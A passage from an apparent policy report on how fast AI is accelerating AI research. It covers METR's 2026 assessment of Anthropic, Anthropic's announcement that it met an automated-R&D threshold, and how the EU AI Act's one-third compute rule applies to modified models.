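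Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and makes methods three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of $9^2=81$ in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

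This part of the threshold concerns the whole research process, which involves people, current models, experiments and new models. A test of a single model with fixed weights could not measure that process.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 measuring the speed of that process. It had access to scores of unreleased models, data on training compute, and about 15 interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's main estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

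The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval understates the uncertainty because the result also depends on analytical choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One possible explanation for the lower all-developer figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

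METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI over the same period, so this number rests largely on judgement.

Staff estimated in informal polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR's researchers considered this very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, making one person's tasks 12 times faster doesn't make a company's progress 12 times faster. The index mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work.

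The assessment is the closest thing to a real-world comparison of the same system with and without AI help. But the acceleration came mostly from people using AI as an assistant, and the work produced new models with new weights. The assessment supports the idea that general models can help their developers build better successors, but it doesn't show that a model with fixed weights extends its own abilities. The published findings also don't separate the contribution of specialised versions from that of ordinary assistance.

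Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The reason is plausible, but without that evidence readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important claims.

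### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The company had not concluded that any current model met the threshold. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that this model did not, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

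A good argument for counting expected progress is that benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will respond late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By Zinner's account, the figures in the private version of that report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of two, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

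But forecasts are harder to check than scores. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Forecasts for future models were also among the material METR could not share.

Anthropic has since postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants laws that limit recursive self-improvement and require testing before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Testing before internal use would matter most for specialised variants, because a company's own agents have the best opportunity to create them.

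### The EU's one-third rule

Safety policies mostly address the company that trains a general model. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting how it was trained. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute as an indicator of significant change, with a threshold of one-third of the compute used to train the original.

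Suppose the original model took $3\times10^{25}$ operations to train. The line is then at $10^{25}$.

| Modification | Training compute | Share of the original | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts, tools or teams of copies | none | 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning to use tools, at Toolformer's share of the cost | $3\times10^{22}$ | 0.1% | No |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned science text, at the share in Davidson's table | $3\times10^{24}$ | 10% | No |
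| Very long further training | $1.2\times10^{25}$ | 40% | Yes |

Every improvement for which Davidson and colleagues list the computation required falls below the line, including those with gains above 20. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour would finish the tool training in about 8,300 hours, for $25,000. Reaching the line would take 2.8 million hours and cost $8.3 million. Real chips rarely run at full speed, so both would cost more, but the ratio would be similar.

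If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) and a third of $10^{23}$ for the rest, according to the law firm Freshfields. At $10^{15}$ operations per second per GPU, the 3,300 GPU-hours of the *Athanor* experiment come to at most $1.2\times10^{22}$ operations, roughly a third of the lower threshold.

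An earlier draft would have covered many more people. MHC's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* reports that the draft set the threshold at about $3\times10^{21}$ operations, whatever the size of the original model. The $25,000 variant in the example would have exceeded that threshold tenfold. Many harmless variants would have exceeded it too, because compute doesn't measure what a variant has learned to do.

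The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is high to support innovation. The Commission doesn't want every fine-tune to count as a new model with a full set of duties, and it expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. Compute is also practical to use because modifiers can work it out from their own records before they start. Measuring a change in capabilities would require tests, which have the same weakness as the tests of the original model.

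Those who cross the line usually have duties only for their modification. The guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, notes an exception for models with systemic risk, whose modifiers take on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission. The line doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that a developer's own fine-tuning, even for a specialised purpose, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer that makes 12 specialists from its general model therefore remains responsible for all of them, while an outsider who makes one powerful specialist for $25,000 will normally have no provider's duties. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission may have some room to treat a cheap variant as a significant change, but its FAQ describes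 the rule as applying specifically above one-third.
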